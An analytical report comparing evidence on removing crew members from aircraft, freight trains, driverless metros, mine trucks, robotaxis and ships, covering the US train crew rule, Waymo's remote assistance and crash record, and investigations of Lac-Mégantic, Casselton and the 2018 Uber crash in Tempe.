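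AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reports that in October the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, agreed to keep discussing single-pilot Citation operations and conceded that the agency could perhaps have worked better with the industry. One possible route combines extra training with an approved modification to the aircraft. AVweb reported that Bedford showed interest but that the FAA had announced no policy change or timetable. AIN also reported that Bedford said single-pilot Citations flown under the exemption had more than twice the accident record of two-pilot operations. That comparison would be much more useful than the published one, but it does not match the description in the FAA's notice. Releasing the data would resolve the discrepancy.

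### One-person trains

Many European trains, including freight trains, have only one driver. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, the largest US freight railroads pointed to train operations in other countries when they opposed a federal rule on train crews. Europe's experience shows that a lone driver can routinely run a train under the right conditions. But European freight trains are usually less than half a mile long, while some American ones are nearly three miles long, so a driver who stops to inspect a faulty car has a much shorter walk in Europe. Help may also arrive sooner there because the network is busier. National accident rates also reflect differences in track, signals, level crossings and the mix of passenger and freight traffic, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of crew size.

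In the United States, only smaller railroads can supply much evidence about one-person crews. Both sides in the Eleventh Circuit case agreed that the largest railroads run all their main-line trains with at least two people, so there is no current record of lone operators on the country's longest main-line freight trains. The Federal Railroad Administration considers smaller railroads' operations generally less complex, so even an excellent record on those railroads would not show that one person could safely run a three-mile train.

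In 2019 the agency said that it knew of no earlier accident involving a one-person crew that a second person could have prevented, and that one-person crews might have contributed to the industry's improving safety record. But in 2016 it had admitted that accident reports and investigations did not generally address crew size, and that it had not collected enough data to draw a conclusion. If investigators seldom ask whether a second person would have helped, they will record few accidents that a second person could have prevented. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended in 2016 that the agency's accident form, which already recorded how many people were on the train, also record how many were in the controlling cab.

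The research supporting a second crew member has a similar weakness, because none of the six reports the agency relied on showed that one-person trains had more accidents. The reports described how the engineer and conductor think and solve problems together, how tired railroad workers become, and how new technology adds to the conductor's mental work. These are plausible reasons to expect a second person to help.

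Railroad workers also gave first-hand accounts. A former engineer described trying to warn a small child on the track with the horn and bell, without success. The conductor then ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to warn the child by sight, and the engineer credited this with saving the child's life. Others described conductors who had opened blocked crossings for ambulances. These accounts show how a second person sometimes helps, but we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how often a lone operator would have found another way.

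When it issued the crew rule in 2024, the agency cited worsening accident figures too. The rate of accidents caused by human factors rose from 0.95 per million train-miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022, an increase of 41%. A narrower category, accidents on main tracks that involved how crews handled trains or how workers assembled them, rose from 28 in 2013 to between 36 and 77 a year from 2018 to 2022. (The agency gives the top of that range as a 75% increase, but going from 28 to 77 is an increase of 175%.)

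These figures are a good reason to worry about railroad safety, but they are hardly evidence about crew size. The largest railroads ran their main-line trains with at least two people, so many of these accidents probably happened to crews of two. The figures are equally weak evidence for an opponent of the rule who argues that a conductor does not prevent such accidents, since nobody knows how many more there would have been with one person on board.

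### What automatic train protection changes

Automatic train protection equipment brakes a train if the driver fails to. The American version, Positive Train Control, is designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering established work zones, and movements through switches left in the wrong position. A conductor might otherwise have caught the engineer's mistake in these cases, so if the equipment works, a second person has fewer of these mistakes left to catch.

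The Federal Railroad Administration replied in its rulemaking that Positive Train Control does not perform eight of a conductor's safety functions, and pointed to outages, malfunctions and failures to start up. One important task the equipment does not perform is securing a stopped train. Federal rules require railroads to check that the handbrakes alone will hold an unattended train, and the agency says a lone operator could not secure a train this way without breaking its braking rules.

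The value of a second person should therefore depend on whether the equipment is working. When it is, the conductor adds little protection against speeding but as much as ever against a fire, a blocked crossing or a runaway. During an outage, the conductor's warnings about speed and signals matter again. A railroad could require a second person, or a lower speed, whenever the system is out of service. The accident rate for one-person trains would then depend partly on how reliably the railroad followed that rule.

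Train protection also complicates the test of equivalent safety. A lone operator with the new equipment may well be safer than two people were without it. But a railroad that already has the equipment on its two-person trains is choosing between one person and two with the same equipment. A regulator has to decide which comparison to use, because a proposal could pass one and fail the other.

### The US train crew rule

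U.S. federal interest in crew size grew after July 2013, when an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration asked an advisory committee to study the subject, but the committee's working group could not agree on a recommendation. In 2016 the agency proposed a two-person minimum with exceptions, but acknowledged that it had no reliable statistics showing which crew size was safer.

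The agency withdrew the proposal in 2019 because of the same lack of data, and also tried to stop states from setting their own minimum crew sizes. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, struck down the withdrawal. The court objected that the agency had in effect created a national one-person rule without supporting evidence and had not addressed commenters' safety concerns.

The agency adopted a two-person rule in April 2024. It applies differently according to the size of the railroad and what its trains carry:

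| Operation | What the railroad must do to use one person |
|---|---|
| Small or regional railroad that had used one-person crews for at least two years | Notify the agency, including for hazardous cargo |
| Small or regional railroad starting one-person crews without the most hazardous cargo | Notify the agency |
| Small or regional railroad starting one-person crews with such cargo | Get approval |
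| Large freight railroad | Get approval |

Railroads that only have to notify the agency must also fit an alerter, keep in regular contact with the lone operator and plan for emergencies. Those that need approval must submit a risk assessment and show that the operation would be "as safe or safer" than one with two people. The public has 60 days to comment, and the agency normally decides within 120 days of receiving the petition. The earlier draft had required only that an operation be "consistent with railroad safety", which is vaguer and less strict. The final rule also dropped the draft's outright ban on one-person crews for trains carrying hazardous materials.

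Six railroads and two trade groups challenged the rule, but the Eleventh Circuit upheld it by two votes to one on August 11, 2026. The majority held that a safety agency may act without accident statistics, relying instead on research, public comments and its own judgement. It also noted that the large railroads had offered no evidence that a second person makes trains less safe, or that crew size makes no difference.

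Judge Branch dissented, arguing that the agency had reversed itself on largely the same evidence. For example, the agency had said that trains had grown longer since 2019, but its source was a report from May 2019 with data that ended in 2017. Branch also objected to the agency's estimate that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years. The estimate covered paperwork and equipment but not the wages of second crew members whom railroads might otherwise have done without. The 2016 proposal had counted some of those wages and put the cost at up to $27.7 million. The agency did not estimate the benefits in dollars because it lacked the data.

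The dissent is persuasive about the evidence. The rise in accidents and the longer trains do little to show whether a conductor would help, and the agency could have explained much more clearly why the six reports deserved more weight in 2024 than in 2019. But the majority only had to decide whether the agency had acted reasonably when nobody knew whether two people are safer than one, and the law lets agencies be cautious. Neither the ruling nor the 2019 withdrawal is therefore evidence of whether two-person trains are safer.

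In September, rail industry groups asked the full 11th Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision expands agencies' authority and conflicts with Supreme Court precedent (Curley, 2026, *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*).

### Who has to prove the case

In most of these decisions, there was too little evidence to show whether a smaller crew was less safe. The decisions differed in which side lost for lack of evidence.

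| Decision | What the evidence showed | Who had to prove the case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners, 1981 | No clear difference in accident rates | In effect, supporters of a third crew member | Two-person crews |
| Citation jets, 1984 | No data specifically showing harm | In effect, opponents of the exemption | One pilot allowed |
| US trains, 2019 | No clear difference | Supporters of a two-person rule | No rule |
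| US trains, 2024 | Still no clear difference | Railroads wanting one person | Two people by default |
| Airline pilots resting in cruise, 2025 | Equivalent safety not demonstrated | Manufacturers and airlines | No approval yet |
| Citation jets, 2026 | About twice the accident rate, cause unclear | Supporters of the exemption | Two pilots required |

In 1984 the FAA answered safety concerns about the Citation exemptions by saying that no data specifically showed a loss of safety. In 2026 it said that the accident figures cast doubt on whether the exemptions met the requirement to show equivalent safety or no adverse effect. There was more evidence by then, but hardly enough to measure the effect of flying without a second pilot. If the FAA had required the same proof in 1984 as in 2026, it would probably never have granted the exemptions.

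A proposal to relax a different safeguard has set off the same argument. US school buses and trucks carrying hazardous materials must stop at railroad crossings even when the warning lights and bells are off, so that the driver can check for a train. NPR's *School buses, hazmats, would no longer have to stop at many railroad* (2026) reports that the Department of Transportation wants to drop this requirement at more than 70,000 crossings with automatic warnings. From 2016 to 2024, trains hit nine hazardous-materials trucks and no school buses. Some opponents cite these low numbers as evidence that the stops work. But the numbers would be the same if the warnings alone were preventing collisions, and regulators say that stopping creates a risk of rear-end crashes. The figures can't settle the dispute without data from comparable crossings where drivers don't stop.

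One argument for putting the burden on whoever wants a smaller crew is that rare disasters can outweigh everything that accident rates measure. Suppose a conductor costs $60 an hour and trains average 20 miles an hour, so that the conductor costs $3 million per million train-miles. If an ordinary accident costs $1 million, the conductor would have to prevent three per million train-miles to justify the expense, which is more than twice the rate of accidents caused by human factors in 2022. But a disaster that killed 47 people would cost over $600 million if each death counted as $13 million, so preventing one every 200 million train-miles would be enough to justify the expense.

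Nobody could check that from the accident record in a reasonable time. Even showing, at 95% confidence, that trains with one-person crews have such disasters less than once in 200 million train-miles would take about 600 million train-miles without a disaster. The decision therefore depends on a judgement about how disasters happen and whether a second person could stop them.

The argument against a strict burden of proof is that it can preserve any job, even one that is no longer useful. Railroads needed a fireman on steam locomotives, but if they could have dropped the fireman only after proving equal safety from accident statistics, the job might have lasted for decades after locomotives stopped burning coal. In 2019 the Federal Railroad Administration also worried that a two-person rule would hold back automation that could reduce human error. If the rule did make railroads delay that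 equipment, keeping the second person could lead to more deaths as well as higher costs.

If a failure could kill many people and the remaining equipment can't do a crew member's jobs, the burden of proof probably belongs with whoever wants to remove that person. But regulators should accept evidence an applicant can realistically get. A large railroad can't show years of safe one-person operation if it needs that record before it may start, but it can list each of the conductor's jobs, show who or what will do each one, and test those arrangements in simulators and on real trains with a second person still on board.

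A limited trial could follow, provided the regulator decides beforehand what to measure. The FAA expected the 1984 exemption to supply data for future rules, yet 42 years later its published comparison still lacked flight hours. The train rule is better because railroads with special approval must report safety and operating data every year. They could also record events that are more frequent than accidents, such as the train protection system having to brake. If there were 50 of these per million train-miles, a trial would need only about 4 million train-miles, instead of 160 million, for a good chance of detecting a 20% rise. If these events were recorded automatically, the trial also wouldn't rely on a lone operator to report mistakes that nobody else saw. The record would still miss problems that the system can't detect, and dealing with some of these is among the conductor's most important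 work, so the trial would need separate drills for fires, breakdowns and runaways.

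## Vehicles and machines with nobody on board

Metros, mine trucks and some taxis run with no staff on board. Equipment, remote workers and sometimes passers-by now do the jobs a driver used to do. Some of these vehicles have a very good record of avoiding crashes, but floods, power cuts and closed lanes have repeatedly left driverless cars stuck in other people's way.

### Metros and mines

Lille, in northern France, opened a driverless metro in 1983, and cities including Copenhagen, Paris and Singapore now have lines with no staff on the trains. In place of a driver, the signalling system keeps trains apart and controls their speed. Tunnels, fences and raised tracks keep people and vehicles away, and on many lines platform doors stop passengers from falling in front of a train. Staff in a control centre watch the line and talk to passengers by intercom, while roving staff travel to trains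 that break down.

A metro can usually make a train safe by stopping it, because the signals hold back the train behind. Serious accidents have been rare, but equipment can fail in ways that a driver might notice. In Yokohama, Japan, in 2019, a driverless train left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors. A driver might have felt the train move the wrong way and braked, though the buffers were only about 25 metres away.

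Most of the evidence on metros comes from operators and accident investigators. This evidence does not isolate the effect of removing the driver, because driverless lines also tend to be newer and better protected, for example by platform doors, which would prevent falls on a line with drivers too.

Mines also restrict access to the zones where driverless haul trucks operate. These trucks, some of which carry more than 200 tonnes of rock, have worked commercially since about 2008, many of them at iron ore mines in Western Australia. They follow mapped routes. Other vehicles in the zone transmit their positions so that the trucks can avoid them, and control-room staff manage the traffic. Collisions can still happen where the trucks mix with people, as in 2014, when a driverless truck at a Western Australian mine collided with a water cart driven by a person.

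Two driverless trucks can collide without hurting anyone, so removing drivers could reduce a mine's injuries even if its trucks collided as often as before. A fair comparison therefore also needs collisions and near misses per hour of work. Mining companies hold most of these figures, so their record is harder to check than that of driverless cars in the United States, where operators must report crashes to a federal regulator.

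### How remote assistance works

Robotaxis drive on city streets that cannot be closed to pedestrians and other drivers, so they will meet situations their software cannot interpret. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven US developers how their remote staff help. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes workers who can advise a truck but cannot steer, brake or accelerate it. Waymo's letter to the senator explains a similar process in more detail.

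When a Waymo car's software encounters something ambiguous, it sends a question to a pool of remote agents, and the system assigns the question to someone certified to answer that type. The agents do not watch the cars between questions. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and it resolves the vast majority of questions before anyone answers. If an agent suggests something, such as a path around an obstacle, the software can follow or reject the suggestion.

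Remote agents can't catch a hazard that the software has missed. A Waymo agent looks at the road only after the car has sent a question, whereas a second pilot can look out of the window at any time.

Remote staff can't prevent a collision at the last moment either. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, but a full response takes seconds because a person has to look at the scene. A car travelling at 65 mph covers about 7 metres in 250 milliseconds and about 145 metres in five seconds. Waymo leaves all emergency braking and steering to the software.

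Delay matters more if the remote worker is driving. Tesla says in its letter that its staff may take direct control as a last resort, when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the companies' replies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's 10 mph limit, a car moves about 1.3 metres in that time, so a late reaction can still cause damage, though less than at a higher speed.

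If the link fails, the vehicle has to operate on its own. Waymo designs its cars to keep driving until they find somewhere to pull over, and Aurora designs its trucks to pull safely off the freeway if nobody answers. This should work well on roads with a wide, clear shoulder. But as Markey's office points out, it depends on the vehicle being able to reach a safe place without the advice it requested.

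All the companies also told the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. That safeguard failed in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, according to the NTSB, the US accident investigator. A Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Several human drivers also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

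Markey's office has criticised Waymo for employing about half its agents in the Philippines, but this agent was in the United States. A simpler explanation is that the software sent the question to an agent because it could not determine the answer itself, so it had little basis for rejecting the agent's answer. In such cases the agent is the only check on the decision.

Remote staff can do more once something has gone wrong. In January 2026 a Waymo that had been travelling at 17 mph hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. But if the child had been badly hurt, passengers or passers-by would have had to give first aid.

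In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide and more than 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. The number on the road per agent was lower because some cars are always parked or charging. The fleet drove more than 4 million miles a week, so each agent on duty covered about 340 miles of driving an hour. It is hard to tell whether that is enough staff because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote workers intervene. There is no federal standard for remote assistance.

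### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence that a car can do without a driver comes from the company that runs the largest US fleet. In September 2026 Waymo published results for 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. A separate Waymo page sets out the method, with crash rates up to March 2026:

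| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The human crash rates come from police reports and traffic data for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police.

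Without that last adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.7 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 73% lower. The airbag figures have no such adjustment and show a similar improvement. The improvement was greatest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 13 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 340. It was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 73 instead of 139, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

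The serious-injury figure rests on only about three crashes, compared with about 50 expected for human drivers. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. Deaths are too rare to compare. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving, which works out to only three or four deaths per 270 million miles.

Some doubts would remain even with more miles. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day. The human figures include drunk drivers and old cars, which makes them a fair guide to how robotaxis change road safety today, but a sober professional in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo did the analysis itself, although peer-reviewed journals have published the method and outsiders can check the analysis against the crash reports.

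The comparison is also between cars with one driver and cars with none, so it does not measure what a second person would add or how much the remote agents contribute. It does not cover freeways either, where Waymo has had more trouble recently. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction zone in California, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the state barred Waymo from its freeways because such incursions kept happening. The company then suspended freeway rides in every city but continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

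The construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but they are a clear example of common-cause failure. The cars run the same software, so if one misreads a closed lane, the next may well do the same. Software updates do not always solve such problems quickly. Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced on November 20 a recall over closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. NHTSA is investigating why Waymos kept passing stopped school buses after a late 2025 update meant to prevent it.

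### When many cars need help at once

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that this caused no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and agents took longer to answer, so some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

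Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The company says that some of these stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion, and that more than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals. It also reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. (Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to confuse stops with cars.)

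Agents who normally keep up with a fleet's requests can fall behind when the cars need help more often. For example, 70 agents who each take 30 seconds to answer a request can together answer 140 a minute. If 800 cars each drive for ten minutes between requests, they send about 76 a minute, and the agents keep up. If traffic signals lose power and the cars drive for only three minutes between requests, the agents would have to answer about 229 a minute to keep up. Because they can answer only 140, the average car waits about 2.7 minutes for an answer instead of 30 seconds.

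Twice as many agents would solve the problem in this example, but the company would have to pay for them on ordinary days too. If every car had a driver, 800 people would be available without anyone having to plan for a blackout.

The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so the same event could increase the need for help and weaken the link used to provide it. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the result an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This seems fair, because signals had been failing from about noon and Waymo could have withdrawn its cars before the queue formed.

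Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also now notify the cars that an area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests. The second change is probably more useful, because it reduces the need for help instead of relying on staff to react faster. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars or when it would increase its capacity.

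A whole fleet can also fail at once without any outside emergency. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan because of what police called a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some stopped on elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. A person in each car might have been able to drive it away, or at least help the passengers get out safely.

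Floods have caused similar trouble. A Waymo passenger in Atlanta got stuck three times on one trip in May 2026, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The app estimated that roadside help would take 54 minutes, and a human Uber driver eventually picked her up. She said that a remote agent had twice reversed the car manually, although Waymo had told Senator Markey that its staff do not drive the cars. The agent may instead have suggested a path that the car then followed, which a passenger could easily mistake for remote driving.

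Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its Atlanta service after that storm and its San Francisco service during another in November. Suspending a taxi service is a sensible response to a flood, and much easier than suspending a flight that has already taken off, but it works only if the company acts before its cars enter floodwater.

### Taking out the monitor

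Tesla began its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with employees in the front seats as safety monitors. On January 22, 2026, it began offering some rides without them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). At first, other Teslas with monitors inside followed these cars closely, as Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* reported. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* cited a tracking site that had found no more than eight cars running without monitors and had not seen at least four of them for a month.

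Fortune (2026) counted 14 Tesla robotaxi crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's figure for human drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. The comparison is rough because robotaxi companies must report slight contact that a human driver might ignore. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

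Nearly all of Tesla's 800,000 miles came before it removed the monitors, so the figure provides almost no evidence about the effect of removing them. It does suggest that many small crashes happened even with a monitor present. Monitors can also fail to prevent serious crashes, as when an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in 2018.

Cars have also crashed under remote control. According to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, Tesla had filed 36 reports of robotaxi incidents by the autumn of 2026, and in five of them a remote operator had taken control before the collision. The cars hit a parked SUV, a dumpster, a tree stump, a fence and a construction barrier, and none of the known speeds was above 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was behind the wheel in two of these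 crashes. In one, the monitor asked for help, and the remote operator drove the car over a kerb and into the fence.

These crashes show that an extra person with access to the controls can cause an accident, as the theory of redundancy predicts. The rate of such accidents can't be calculated from them, because Tesla does not disclose how many times its staff take over. Remote operators also take over cars that are already in awkward places, so even very good operators would probably have more bumps per mile than an ordinary driver.

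Tesla's Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Without the distance driven and the severity of each crash, nobody can tell whether human drivers would have done better or worse.

Aurora's observers had a more practical role. If bad weather forced a truck to pull over, the observer could switch to manual control and finish the trip, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025). Without an observer, the truck has to wait for the weather to improve or for somebody to collect it. Waiting on a freeway shoulder is also more dangerous than waiting at a city kerb.

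Aurora planned to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). Its chief executive said the trucks had driven 250,000 driverless miles by January with a perfect safety record. At 95% confidence, driving that far without a crash would rule out only crash rates above about 12 per million miles, roughly three times the human rate for injury crashes on the city streets where Waymo drives. An observer was on board for many of those miles, so the record is even weaker evidence of how safe the trucks are with an empty cab.

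### Ships

Crewless ships have much less of a track record than cars. The IMO's voluntary code took effect on July 1, 2026, and ships that follow it must still comply with SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. The code also covers remotely operated and autonomous ships with crew on board, according to NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which relies on a draft text. A ship's operation under the code is therefore not necessarily evidence about removing the crew.

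The IMO plans to collect experience before making the rules binding. Cyprus Mail reports that a working group was due to begin developing this trial phase in December 2026, with work on a mandatory version continuing in 2028 and adoption expected by July 2030. This order makes sense if operators report hours at sea, near misses and remote interventions as well as accidents. There may not be many voyages to learn from. PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026) notes that few ships are yet fully crewless or remotely operated.

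A ship that loses its link to shore may have hours before it meets anything in the open ocean, but only minutes in a busy strait. Wind and current keep moving it after the engine stops. Anchoring is difficult with nobody on board and works only where the water is shallow enough. As in a mine, nobody is there to be hurt, which matters a great deal in a sinking or an engine-room fire, but there is also no crew to fight the fire.

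### Where an empty vehicle is workable

Removing the last person is easiest where the operator controls the site, the machine can stop safely and few bystanders are nearby. The operations compare as follows:

| Operation | Control of the site | Safety of stopping | Bystanders | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro | High | Usually safe, though passengers may need rescue | Few on the track | Decades |
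| Mine haul truck | High | Usually safe | Few, mostly trained workers | Since about 2008, largely held by companies |
| Robotaxi | Low | Often safe, but can block traffic | Many | Strong for Waymo on city streets, weak for freeways and for Tesla |
| Driverless truck | Low | Depends on the shoulder | Many, at high speed | Too short |
| Crewless cargo ship | Low | Poor in strong currents or busy waters | Few at sea, more near port | Almost none |

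Waymo has avoided crashes on open streets full of bystanders, so a controlled site is not essential for that. A controlled site matters more when a vehicle stops and can't continue. A stalled metro train delays its own line and a stalled haul truck delays its owner's mine, but a stalled robotaxi can delay an ambulance, so the company saves the driver's wages while other people bear some of the consequences.

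Before a fleet grows, regulators could test how it copes when many cars need help at once. In a drill, a company would cut the link to several hundred cars at the same time, with some traffic lights out and some roads closed, and measure how long each car took to get out of the way. Staff could sit in the cars and intervene only if someone was in danger. Crash rates per million miles would not reveal this weakness, because a fleet can drive for months before all its cars need help on the same evening.

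## What accident investigations say about the missing person

Investigators can try to work out what a particular missing person would have done, which accident rates cannot show. They reconstruct the accident minute by minute and ask what a second person would have been doing at each point and whether that would have prevented it. The answer is partly guesswork and depends on whom they imagine, since an alert colleague who speaks up would have prevented many accidents that a tired or deferential one would not.

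### A parked train at Lac-Mégantic

On the evening of July 5, 2013, a locomotive engineer working alone parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, and took a taxi to a hotel. Shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed about seven miles away in the centre of Lac-Mégantic, and the fires and explosions killed 47 people.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* explains how the train's brakes failed to hold. The engineer set hand brakes on seven vehicles and left on the locomotives' air brakes, which needed a running engine to maintain pressure. The engineer then tested the hand brakes without releasing the air brakes, so the test could not show whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train. Later the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, and the air brakes slowly lost pressure.

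The train started to roll when its total braking force had fallen to about 146,000 pounds. The air brakes still supplied 97,400 pounds of that, and the seven hand brakes supplied about 48,600, a third of what the train needed. At the same average force per brake, holding the train without the air brakes would have taken about 21 hand brakes, rather than the nine the railroad's instructions called for.

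The investigators found that two-person crews at this railroad set the required minimum number of brakes more consistently than lone engineers, but the minimum was too low. A conductor who made sure that the engineer followed those instructions would therefore not have prevented the accident. The conductor would have had to notice that the brake test was wrong. The investigators thought that the engineer probably would not have recognised the need for more brakes even with a second crew member there.

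A conductor would have been more likely to help with the smoke. The lead locomotive had run badly all evening and was smoking heavily when the engineer, who had been awake for more than 17 hours, parked it. The engineer asked a rail traffic controller in Maine for an opinion but suggested the problem would settle on its own, and they agreed to leave it until morning. Neither mentioned a company procedure that required crews to shut down a locomotive with abnormal smoke. The only person at the scene who questioned the decision was the taxi driver, who had noticed oil droplets landing on the windshield. A conductor would have seen the same smoke and had more authority than a taxi driver, but might also have accepted the engineer's view.

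A larger crew would probably have made no difference once the engineer had left, because a conductor would have gone off duty too. When the fire broke out, the railroad could not reach an employee who knew locomotives and sent a track foreman instead. Nobody started another locomotive to keep up the air pressure.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada could not conclude whether single-person operation contributed to the Lac-Mégantic accident, and did not list it among the 18 causes and contributing factors. The investigators also describe a 1996 accident on another Quebec railway to which single-person operation did contribute, so their finding does not simply reflect a reluctance to criticise small crews. Lac-Mégantic started the debate that led to the US train crew rule, but it is weaker evidence for a second crew member than its place in that debate suggests.

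The accident is stronger evidence about how the railroad introduced one-person trains. In its risk assessment, the railroad concentrated on moving trains and never considered how one person would secure a train at the end of a shift. Even without a conductor, a second person was available to check the engineer's work. The controller who took the engineer's call that the train was secure was also a qualified engineer who had secured trains at Nantes, but the railroad had no procedure for asking how many hand brakes were on or how the engineer had tested them. The siding next to the main track also had a derail, a device that throws a runaway train off the rails before it can go far, but the railroad was storing other cars there and parked the oil train on the main track, which had no derail.

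### What the larger crew did at Casselton

The fire at Casselton, North Dakota, later that year shows what extra people can do after an accident. NTSB's *BNSF Railway Train Derailment and Subsequent Train Collision* describes a grain train carrying an engineer, a conductor, a supervisor and a student engineer. According to Progressive Railroading's *NTSB* (2017), investigators determined that a broken axle set off the accident. Thirteen grain cars derailed, and one blocked the next track, where an oil train was approaching.

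The grain train's crew broadcast a warning at once. The oil train's engineer and conductor did not hear it because they were on another radio channel, reporting that they had left a section of track, as their rules required. About 33 seconds after passing the front of the grain train, they saw the derailed car, and they hit it at 42 mph. The NTSB's chairman said that only a few seconds passed between the sighting and the collision (Insurance Journal, 2017). The six people on the two trains could not prevent the accident. With another radio, the second person on the oil train could have listened to the other channel and might have prevented it.

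The grain train's student engineer borrowed protective clothing and uncoupled oil cars less than ten car lengths from the flames, and the engineer then pulled about 20 of them a quarter of a mile away. This is much easier with one person on the ground and another at the controls, but these two were there by luck. The oil train's own crew had escaped through the rear door of a damaged locomotive. One of the oil train's crew later told investigators of warning a person with a radio that this was the same type of train as the one in Canada, according to Fox Business' *NTSB releases records detailing fiery 2013 derailment near Casselton*.

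Casselton is therefore good evidence for having trained railroad workers near a burning train, and almost none that a conductor prevents collisions.

### The second operator in Tempe

Until late 2017, Uber tested its self-driving cars with two employees in each car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other logged events on a laptop in the passenger seat. Uber then removed the person with the laptop. On March 18, 2018, one of its cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The remaining operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

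Because the removed employee could not have braked, they would have had to warn the operator. At 40 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 50 metres to stop, a distance the car covers in just under three seconds at that speed. If the operator took another 1.5 seconds to look up after a shout, the shout would have had to come more than four seconds before impact to prevent the collision. A colleague typing on a laptop could easily have failed to warn the operator in time, although a later warning might still have reduced the impact speed.

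Deterrence seems more likely to have worked. The operator looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, and few people would watch television for that long at work beside a colleague. In its 2019 report, the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It found that removing the second employee worsened the effects of that poor oversight. Uber already had cameras facing its operators, but its managers rarely reviewed the recordings. Regular reviews might have provided some of the same deterrence.

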